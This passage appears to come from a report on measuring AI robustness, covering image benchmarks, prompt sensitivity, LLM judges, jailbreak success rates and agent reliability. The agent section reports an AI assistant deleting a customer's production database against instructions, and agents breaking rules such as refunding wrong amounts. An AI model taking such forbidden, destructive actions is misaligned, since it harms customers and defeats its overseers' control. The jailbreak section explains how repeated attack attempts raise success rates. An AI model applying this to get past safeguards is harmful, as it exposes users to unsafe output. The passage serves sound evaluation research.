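A hospital that expects the shifted conditions should probably use B for its adult patients, because B diagnoses more of them correctly and the drop in its accuracy doesn't matter to the person being diagnosed. For children, B is no better than a coin toss, which the overall accuracy of 74% doesn't show. Worst-group accuracy reveals this problem, which is also one of fairness, but only for groups that someone has listed, and its estimates are unreliable for small groups. With 100 children in the test, the 50% figure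 has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

Drop and effective robustness are more useful to researchers. A new training method may raise accuracy everywhere, and they want to know whether it raises accuracy on the shifted data more than a better ordinary model would.

*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, a survey, calls performance "irrelevant" to robustness, so by its definition the coin would be the most robust of the three. Freiesleben and Grote would rule the coin out because they first require adequate performance in ordinary conditions. Their rule suits a hospital better, since a hospital can't tell a working diagnostic system from a coin by a consistency score alone.

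### Snow, blur and a second ImageNet

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known test of artificial but non-hostile changes. They took the ImageNet photographs that researchers use for testing and altered them in 15 ways, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression, each at five strengths. The test measures average accuracy over these changes instead of searching for the worst one, and developers are not supposed to train their models on these changes.

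Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ as the error rate at strength $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The model's main score is the average over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage, and lower is better. A relative version first subtracts each model's error rate on clean images from its terms in the numerator and denominator, so it measures how much worse the corruption makes each model.

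Both measures are scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, a later network, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. It scored 76.7 on the main measure and 105 on the relative one. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raised its error rate slightly more, as in the case of B and A. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks. The larger ResNeXt-101 improved on both measures, scoring 62.2 and 80.1.

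Artificial snow is convenient because a program can add it to any picture, but few users will ever send a model such pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to introduce no change at all. They built a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2, by collecting 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paying online workers to check them under nearly the same instructions.

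Every model did worse on it, typically by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described them well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

Chance can't explain the drop, since with 10,000 images it accounts for about one point either way. The results also count against overfitting to the old test, which was a concern because researchers had been tuning models against the same ImageNet pictures for almost ten years. If the latest models had become good at those pictures only, gains on the old test should have brought less and less on the new one. But the slope is above 1, so each point gained on the old test went with slightly more than a point on the new one.

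Recht and colleagues therefore suspected the choice of images. Workers had picked out the pictures that showed a given object, and a picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. The main version of the new test matched the original on this measure. When the team used the pictures that workers had picked most often, the average model scored 2 points higher than on the original test. All the pictures in both versions had correct labels, so a detail of the selection rule changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

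The matching turned out to be faulty. Selection frequencies based on about ten workers are noisy, and an ambiguous picture can get a high frequency by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias this noise had caused. Only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. ImageNetV2 is therefore weaker evidence that models are fragile than it first seemed. It is also fairly good evidence that a drop in accuracy can come from the test.

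### Do gains on artificial changes carry over?

If artificial snow and blur represented natural change well, developers could improve their models on ImageNet-C and expect them to handle natural changes better too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* tested this with 204 models in 213 settings. It counted a shift as natural only if nobody had modified the images. Besides ImageNetV2, the natural shifts included household objects in unusual scenes and neighbouring frames of a video.

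The gains barely carried over to ImageNetV2. Among models outside the baseline, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. For adversarial attacks, it was −0.05. Most techniques designed to make models robust did not make them more robust to the natural changes.

More varied training data helped slightly in several cases. A model trained with an extra 300 million images scored 7.5 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet test, where the baseline predicted a drop of 8.6. Another model trained on the same 300 million images did slightly worse than the baseline predicted. People score about equally well on the two tests, so bad images probably don't explain all of the remaining drop.

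The video results show why the paper uses two measures. Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points above the baseline when the testers picked the worst of several nearly identical frames. However, their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so a user would have been better off without adversarial training.

There were exceptions. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without that training. Hendrycks and Dietterich had also found that an adversarial defence that other researchers had already broken still cut by 41% the rate at which a network changed its answer under small, ordinary alterations.

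The different kinds of robustness may still be related. The correlations describe averages over many corruptions, and some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than others. But a model with a good score on ImageNet-C still needed to be tested on real data that had changed naturally.

### Accuracy on the line

The straight line that Recht and colleagues found raised the possibility that nobody needed to measure robustness separately. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on standard and shifted data across a range of tasks. The shifted data included satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras. For many shifts, a line through the results explained over 95% of the variation between models. Old methods that compare a picture with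 stored examples fell on the same line as modern networks, and so did models trained on less data or for less time.

Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple account of how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, each model has a skill $s$, and the model labels the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the model's accuracy is

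$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

A second test has its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but a model's $s$ stays the same. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the model's accuracy on each test gives a linear function of $s$, so the two transformed accuracies are also linear functions of each other. For example, if both tests have $\sigma = 1$ and the second is harder by 0.5, a model that scores 80% on the first scores about 69% on the second, and one that scores 90% on the first scores about 82%. The better model loses 8 points instead of 11 although neither has any special robustness, which is a good reason not to judge a training method by the drop alone.

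The account depends on the same images being difficult for every model, which isn't true under some shifts. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs. They also proved that, in a simplified setting, a line appears if the shift's direction is random and independent of the models. An attacker who picks the direction after seeing the models can destroy the linear pattern, as expected from the earlier tests of adversarial attacks.

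Models with higher standard accuracy can even have lower accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that this can happen when some training labels are wrong and the data contain many features irrelevant to the task. A model can use these features to memorise the wrong labels. This may not lower its standard accuracy, but it makes the model depend on features that can change in other data.

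### Equal on the test, different in use

The most worrying exception in Miller and colleagues' study was a medical task, deciding whether a small patch of breast tissue contained a tumour. The shifted data came from a hospital that had supplied no training images, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the standard test, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

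This is an example of underspecification, a term that Alexander D'Amour and colleagues brought into wide use in machine learning in 2020. The training data and the standard test don't determine which of several very different models the developer gets.

Suppose the doctors at one hospital write a note on nearly every X-ray that shows pneumonia. One classifier learns to recognise the shadow on the lung and another the handwriting. Both score 95% on test images from the same hospital, which have similar notes. At a hospital where nobody writes on X-rays, the second classifier is useless. Which rule a network learns can depend on arbitrary details, such as the random values of its initial weights.

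Telling the two apart requires testing on X-rays without notes. More images from the first hospital would not help, since they would have notes too. A result at a new hospital also applies only to the trained model that was tested. If the company retrains its classifier and gets the same 95%, the new version may have learned the other rule, so the hospital should test again.

Miller and colleagues found that random variation between training runs explained only part of the variation in results. The results still varied widely when the researchers averaged each type of model over ten runs. Training on artificially altered copies of the images narrowed the spread considerably but didn't eliminate it.

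A high standard score predicts shifted accuracy very well for some changes and hardly at all for others, and it is hard to know in advance which case applies. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) mentions one check that requires no labels from the new setting. Earlier researchers had found that the rate at which pairs of models agree also tends to follow a line, and that this line can indicate whether the one for accuracy holds. A hospital could run this check on its own images before paying specialists to label them.

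### Models that have seen much of the web

All these tests rely on the changed data being new to the model. That was easy to arrange when researchers trained models on ImageNet, which contains few pictures of falling snow. But many newer models learn from huge collections of images scraped from the web, where blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures are common.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a large collection of web images used to train models, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a model can handle unfamiliar corruptions, or only that it was trained on similar images. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work on a milder form of this problem, in which training methods seemed to improve robustness in general but worked because they altered images in ways that resembled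 the ImageNet-C corruptions.

Their replacement uses six distortions that they designed to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The test has more than 130,000 images in 16 broad classes, such as dogs and boats. Li and colleagues ran 58 vision models on it, tried GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of it, and had 19 people classify distorted images in a laboratory.

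Scores varied much more than on ImageNet-C. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, although people did better on the most severe version of one that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. People had been far ahead in comparable tests a few years earlier. However, the people had only 2.5 seconds to look at each image, and models and people tended to make different mistakes. Even so, it is no longer safe to assume that models fail on unfamiliar distortions that people can handle, especially since the models tested are now old.

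It is harder to show that the six distortions are unfamiliar. Li and colleagues argue this partly on the grounds that models that do well on ImageNet-C do worse on LAION-C. But difficulty doesn't prove unfamiliarity, since a badly blurred photograph is hard even for a model that has seen thousands of them. Better evidence comes from a statistical comparison of image features, which puts LAION-C at a distance of about 70 from the LAION collection, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. However, two of the distortions resemble some that Kaufmann and colleagues published in 2019.

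The test can also lose its value quickly if models train on similar images. When Li and colleagues trained one model on images with the same distortions, its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on the stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines. They did this to show that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify them, but scores could also rise if such images entered ordinary training data. A request not to train on the test won't stop a program that collects images automatically.

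How much prior exposure to a tested change matters depends on the purpose of the test. The four-part definition of robustness does not include what a model has seen before. A clinic with a poor camera needs accurate answers on blurred images, and a model trained on millions of blurred images may suit it well. Familiarity is a problem when someone uses the score to predict how the model will handle changes that nobody has listed, because success on a familiar kind of blur is weak evidence about those changes.

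### The choice of reference test

Effective robustness is also harder to measure when models learn from web data, because the baseline needs a standard test and models with different training data have no obvious one in common. Earlier studies used ImageNet as the standard test for CLIP models, which learn from web images and their captions, and reported remarkable effective robustness.

Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test for both. When ImageNet was the standard test, the YFCC models were mostly above the line for the ImageNet models. When the standard test was drawn from YFCC, the order reversed.

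The fictional baseline from before shows how this can happen. Suppose a web-trained model scores 70% on ImageNet, 80% on a test drawn from the kind of data it was trained on, and 62% on the shifted data. The baseline predicts 55% on the shifted data if ImageNet is the standard test, so the model's effective robustness is +7 points. It predicts 66% if the other test is the standard, which makes the effective robustness −4 points. The model looks more robust with ImageNet as the standard test because its lower score there lowers the baseline's prediction.

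Shi and colleagues' solution is to use both standard tests at once. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a model's accuracy on the two, the baseline becomes

$$\beta(x_1, x_2) = \text{expit}\big(w_1\,\text{logit}(x_1) + w_2\,\text{logit}(x_2) + b\big)$$

where $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, expit reverses it, and the numbers $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ come from fitting the formula to many models. For the models that the team trained on LAION data, average effective robustness over four shifted tests had been 5.96 points with ImageNet as the only standard. With both standards it was zero. On ImageNet-R, the share of the variation that the baseline explained rose from 22% to 98%.

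Some CLIP models that Shi and colleagues downloaded or adjusted afterwards still scored several points above the new baseline on particular tests, and the team leaves open what those gains mean. The correction does not make any model less accurate, so a CLIP model that recognises sketches is still a good choice for sorting them. The correction changes the explanation for CLIP's performance, from a training method that copes better with change to training data that already covered much of that change.

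The method requires knowing each model's training data, which many companies keep private. Outsiders therefore can't calculate this version of effective robustness for those companies' models, or be sure that any public test was absent from the training data. The safest test data are created after the developer trains the model, such as a hospital's X-rays from last month. Testing on those X-rays can show how accurate the model is at that hospital, but not whether it would be as accurate on kinds of images that weren't in its training data.

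## Language models and agents: what should stay the same

A classifier picks from a short list of labels, so a tester can see immediately whether its answer has changed and whether it is right. Language models write text instead, so researchers' definitions of robustness for classifiers fit them badly.

One difficulty is that many answers can be acceptable. Suppose a user types "Suggest a name for my bakery" and later "What could I call my bakery?" A model that answers "Crumb" the first time and "The Morning Loaf" the second fails the prediction-change test, but both answers serve the user equally well. Paul and Nandy (2026) note in *Governance-as-Code* that accuracy is well defined for a classifier, whereas a text generator has unlimited possible outputs.

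No measure of distance between sentences matches how much they differ in meaning, either. "Remind me to take the tablet at 8 am" and "Remind me to take the tablet at 8 pm" differ by one letter, but a model that treats them alike could harm someone. "How do I cancel?" and "I don't want to pay for this any more, what do I press?" share few words but need the same answer. A ball large enough to contain both cancellation requests would also contain a huge number of unrelated requests.

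Programs that score similarity of meaning don't solve this. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reworded the instructions they gave to language models that grade other models' answers. A standard program rated the versions as almost identical in meaning, at 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1, yet agreement between the resulting grades ranged from chance level to fairly high. Higher similarity scores didn't go with greater agreement. The narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to detect, but anyone using the scores to choose safe rewordings would be working in that range.

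Finally, a change of wording should sometimes change the answer even though the question is the same. For example, if a model answers "What is a mortgage?" and "I'm nine. What is a mortgage?" with the same explanation of amortisation, it is stable, but its answer doesn't help the child.

So in the four-part form, the target can't be the text itself, and no formula for the size of a change can define the domain. Somebody has to judge which rewordings preserve the request. Usually a language model writes the rewordings, and people or other models check them. Subasic and colleagues had raters score whether pairs of instructions required the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100, so even approved rewordings are only roughly equivalent. The result covers only the rewordings tested. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models which of two things they would deal with first,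 such as an unframed watercolour or a healthy dog in a waterproof coat, both out in the rain. Rewording the questions produced no reliable shift in the four models it checked, but the paper limits this finding to the rewrites it used.

Researchers have mostly studied three targets: the quality of a model's answers, its refusal of harmful requests, and its success at longer tasks.

### The same quality of answer in other words

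In 2023 it looked as if punctuation alone could wreck a model's performance. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, left the words of their prompts alone and varied the formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and the way the options were numbered. For each of 53 tasks they sampled ten formats $p_1, \dots, p_{10}$ and measured the spread:

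$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{acc}(p_i) - \min_i \text{acc}(p_i)$$

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for the model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The spread persisted with larger models and with more worked examples in the prompt. Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points in a different format.

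Most of these results relied on probability ranking, in which the tester checks which of the permitted answers the model assigns the highest probability, rather than reading what the model writes. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that this and other rigid scoring rules caused much of the measured sensitivity to prompt wording, because a model can give the right answer in a form that the rule doesn't recognise. They tested seven models on questions from six tests, using 12 prompt templates for each test. They then compared the usual scoring with that of a second language model, which judged whether each written answer matched the correct one.

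On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge did the scoring, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also varied less between templates. The average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

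Remedies other than a language model judge are possible. On a set of mathematics problems, the usual scoring program could already recognise two equal expressions as equal, and its rankings were as steady as the judge's. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found a related fault in probability scoring, which can favour an option because of how the test's writers phrased it. Scoring each option by the best of several phrasings brought models' results in English and Spanish closer together.

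Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their evidence is good for average accuracy but weaker for the answer to a single question, as their own check by human markers shows. The markers went through 50 questions from each test in all 12 templates. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. On the rest, whether the user got a correct answer depended on the template. The 73% figure makes the model seem less consistent than it is, because 12 templates give 12 chances of a deviation. If each template had an independent 2.6% chance of changing a question's usual result, about 73% of questions would still have the same result in all 12.

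Medical models can also keep the same average accuracy while their individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions about microscope slides from cancer patients. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. As with the scanners in the fictional hospital, the gains and losses cancelled out in the average, but a patient's diagnosis could still depend on how the doctor phrased the question.

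One of the models, SlideChat, also shows that stability can be misleading. It answered 74.82% of the questions correctly with the slide and 74.41% without it. Its performance drop was close to zero because it hardly used the slide. When the testers replaced the correct option with "none of the above", its accuracy fell below the 40.7% it could have scored on the original questions by always choosing the most common letter.

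Replacing a rigid scoring rule with a judge also adds a source of sensitivity, because the judge has its own prompt. Subasic and colleagues gave five models the same grading tasks in five wordings and measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Repeating one wording five times gave a κ of 0.89, while using different wordings gave an average of 0.40. Human graders given the reworded instructions reached 0.80.

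This only partly undermines Hua and colleagues' result. Their judge was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer matched it, and switching to a judge from another company barely changed the scores. In Subasic and colleagues' study, agreement was only 0.28 for open-ended grading on a ten-point scale and was highest, at 0.69, for checking whether an answer followed from given evidence. A judge is therefore reasonable for grading questions with a known answer but poor for comparing advice or essays, which have no answer key to use instead.

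Some of the disagreement also comes from reducing a scale to yes-or-no labels. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a language model labelled 1,000 job tasks by how exposed they are to automation. Rewording the model's instructions changed 11% to 16% of the yes-or-no labels, but 96% to 98% of the tasks stayed within one step of their original place on a finer scale. For a task near the cut-off, a small shift is enough to change the yes-or-no label. The labels would pass most robustness tests on the finer scale with a tolerance of one step.

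### Refusing under pressure

When a request is harmful, the target is refusal, and the modifier is anything a hostile user might type. An attempt to get around a model's safeguards this way is called a jailbreak. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed under a stated procedure.

Much depends on that procedure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually count goals rather than attempts. A goal is one harmful request, and studies differ in how many tries they allow at each. If every try has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

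$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 1\%$, at least one of ten tries succeeds about 9.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 tries succeeds about 63% of the time. A company could therefore truthfully report a 1% attack success rate for a system that an attacker with 100 tries would defeat more often than not.

Chouldechova and colleagues found such a mismatch in a published comparison, which reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one on the same model. The comparison used one answer per request for the older method but the most promising of 392 for the new one. Even a method with a 1% chance of success per answer would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two rates.

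A reader also cannot use the formula to convert one kind of rate into the other, because it assumes that every request has the same chance of success. If 1% of requests succeed every time and the other 99% never do, the success rate is 1% whether each request is tried once or 100 times. When Chouldechova and colleagues ran one model under 49 different settings, the single-try rate stayed at about 20% under most settings, while the rate for at least one success in 49 tries varied a good deal.

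Two rates that count the same thing can still mislead if the measurements are poor, as when some of the test requests aren't harmful. One published set of 160 requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering the set's ten requests about politics would clearly break the relevant company policy in one case, might break it in seven, and would not in two. A model that answers harmless requests gets a worse score without being less safe.

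The judge can also make different mistakes on different systems. If a system's true rate of harmful answers is $\alpha$, and the judge flags a share $t$ of the harmful answers and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the rate it reports will on average be

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. If the judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. If it flags 90% of the second system's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks much less safe, even though the two are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to publish the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack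 method, which few testers do.

### The resilience gap

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI systems, has tried to make such measurements comparable with its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark. It puts the same harmful requests to a system twice, first plainly and then in disguise, and has the same judge assess both sets of answers. The resilience gap is the difference

$$\text{RG} = \text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

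where NVR, the non-violating response rate, is the share of answers that don't break the benchmark's safety rules. In an early version, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 systems received a lower grade under attack than without one, and none received a higher grade.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller version on eight models with downloadable weights, using 264 requests in 11 categories of harm. The share of unsafe answers rose 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%.

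| Category | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |
| All 11 categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 points |

The gap was largest in the categories where models refused most often without an attack, since there were more refusals for an attack to overturn. Under attack, the rates were fairly similar across categories.

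The average gap fell from 19.8 points in the early version to 7.57 in the new one. Maple and colleagues warn that the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions. The fall therefore doesn't show that models have improved. The three smaller models in the new test had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure.

Three of the five larger models had a negative gap, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. They may have recognised the disguise and refused for that reason alone. They may also have failed to understand the request, or the judge may have failed to understand the answer. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would count as robustness in any useful sense.

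The gap also has the same weakness as the performance drop. A system that gives unsafe answers to 30% of requests with or without an attack has a gap of zero, while one that goes from 2% to 12% has a gap of 10 points, even though most people would prefer the second system. MLCommons avoids this problem by grading systems on their rate of unsafe answers under attack compared with that of a reference system.

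The judge's errors are harder to deal with. When Maple and colleagues checked it against human labels, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates cannot hold for the benchmark's own answers. By Chouldechova and colleagues' formula, a judge with those error rates would report a rate of at least 37.9% for any model, even one that never misbehaves, but the reported rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than the benchmark's typical answer. We therefore don't know how large the judge's error is on the benchmark, and if it flags safe answers more often when the request was disguised, part of the 7.57-point difference between the two rates comes from the judge. Maple and colleagues say that the rates should not be read as precise estimates, and they plan a new judge for the next version.

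Each answer in the benchmark also comes from a single exchange. If an attacker could try all 11 of the attacks that counted towards the result on each request, the success rate would stay at about 19% if they all succeeded on the same requests, but would rise to about 90% if they succeeded independently. The benchmark uses known attacks and does not adapt them to each model, so a determined attacker might do better. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, instead measures how much it would cost an attacker to get past a model's safeguards reliably. One advantage of this measure is that it includes the cost of repeated tries, so nobody has to choose a value of $K$.

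### Agents that have to finish a job

An agent is a language model that works in steps and uses tools, for example to search the web, edit files or issue refunds, so its mistakes can do direct damage. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database despite instructions not to. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and argue that the usual measure, the average share of tasks an agent completes, is not enough to judge how it will behave in use. They draw on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four parts, one of which is robustness.

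| Part | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task? | Run each task five times under the same conditions |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rewords the task? | Divide accuracy after the change by accuracy before it |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Ask for its confidence after each task and compare |
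| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how serious are the violations? | Have another model review the record of each run |

The central measure of consistency starts from $p$, the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. Each task scores

$$(2p-1)^2$$

and the agent's consistency is the average of these scores over all its tasks.

Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their runs on ten tasks. One completes the same six tasks every time and never the other four, so it scores 1. The other completes each task in three runs out of five and scores 0.04. Only the first agent's user can learn which tasks to give it. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

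Robustness is a ratio, and Rabanser and colleagues cap it at 1 so that improvements don't count:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy after the change}}{\text{accuracy before}},\, 1\right)$$

An agent that falls from 80% to 72% and one that falls from 40% to 36% both score 0.9, although the first has lost twice as many points.

Predictability includes both calibration and discrimination. An agent that always states a confidence of 70% and succeeds 70% of the time is well calibrated, but its user still can't tell which results to check. Discrimination measures whether the agent gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. The Brier score combines the two. It is the average over tasks of the squared difference $(c-y)^2$ between the stated confidence $c$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Rabanser and colleagues subtract this average from 1, so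 that a higher score is better.

The agent that always states 70% scores 0.79. An agent with the same success rate that states 95% for every success and 30% for every failure scores about 0.97.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, always with the highest severity, therefore scores 0.98, which looks excellent. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. The overall score is the plain average of the other three parts.

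They also admit that none of this is reliability in the engineer's usual sense, the probability that a system works without failure for a set time under set conditions. Nobody has fixed the conditions or the mix of tasks for agents, and people don't always agree on what counts as a failure. For example, an agent might give the right refund to the right customer but skip the identity check. The phrase "any circumstances" in the official definitions also leaves the conditions unspecified.

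A high score isn't always desirable either. An agent that tests software should do the same thing every time, but one that suggests bakery names should vary its suggestions. Rabanser and colleagues let users drop or reweight the parts that don't suit their purpose, so their overall score is one of many possible ways to combine them.

### Did more capable models become more robust?

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which require searching the web and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. The team repeated each task, had GPT-4o reword the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability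 of 20%, and changed the names and formats of the data.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The team concludes that gains in capability have produced only small gains in reliability.

That conclusion applies to some parts more than others. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed formats, scoring close to the maximum on τ-bench and high on GAIA. These tests were perhaps too easy, and left newer models little room to improve. The models differed more when instructions were reworded. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, whereas an agent searching the web can misread a question at the start and spend the rest of the task looking for the wrong thing. Even so, the newest models generally handled reworded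 instructions somewhat better than older ones, and robustness on GAIA was one of the few areas that improved more than marginally.

Calibration also improved, and the newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some recent models did worse than their predecessors.

Progress was least evident in consistency. Agents that could complete a task on one run often failed on another. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task.

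The formula may account for some of this. An agent that used to complete a task one time in ten and now completes it half the time has improved, but its consistency on that task has fallen from 0.64 to zero. If newer models have half learned many of GAIA's harder tasks, their gains in capability explain part of the missing progress in reliability. Scores for individual tasks would show how large this effect is, but an average over the whole benchmark hides it.

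The formula also supports the objection that agents will become reliable without separate work once models are good enough. An agent that completes each task 95% of the time has a consistency of 0.81, and at 99% this rises to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only near perfect accuracy, and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve. That is a fair answer for research, but the objection is stronger for a company whose agent does one narrow job and may actually reach 99%.

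The study was also limited to two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and it relied on a language model to judge safety violations. It had only 26 airline tasks, so the result of a single task changes accuracy on them by almost 4 percentage points.

Evidence on the other two targets is weaker. Subasic and colleagues say that newer models are just as sensitive to the wording of grading instructions, but their evidence is how much GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 agree with each other, which doesn't show how much either model changes when the wording does. In the jailbreak benchmark, larger models lost less under attack than smaller ones. Maple and colleagues call this result preliminary because they tested only eight models, and the negative gaps make it hard to interpret.

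How reliable an agent needs to be depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act alone. A programmer reads a coding assistant's suggestions before using them, so an unpredictable failure usually wastes a few minutes, but nobody reviews the decisions of an airline's unattended refund agent before it sends the money. If that agent fails on 10% of requests, all of the same kind, such as bookings paid for in two currencies, the airline can send those requests to its staff. If the failures are random, the staff have to check every refund, and the agent saves the airline very little.

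## Where robustness meets fairness and security

If an odd phrasing makes the airline's refund agent pay the wrong amount, that is a robustness problem. It is also a security problem if a fraudster chose the phrasing, and a fairness problem if the agent mostly misreads customers writing in a second language. One failure can therefore count against all three aims, even though statements of principle list them separately.

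### How the lists divide them

In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which ministers last revised in 2024. Fairness falls under the second of its five principles, along with privacy, human rights and the rule of law. Robustness shares the fourth with security and safety. Under the fourth principle, systems should "function appropriately" in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, without unreasonable safety or security risks. This covers both natural conditions such as fog and deliberate misuse such as fraud, and the wording does not separate robustness from security. The fairness principle also addresses intentional misuse.

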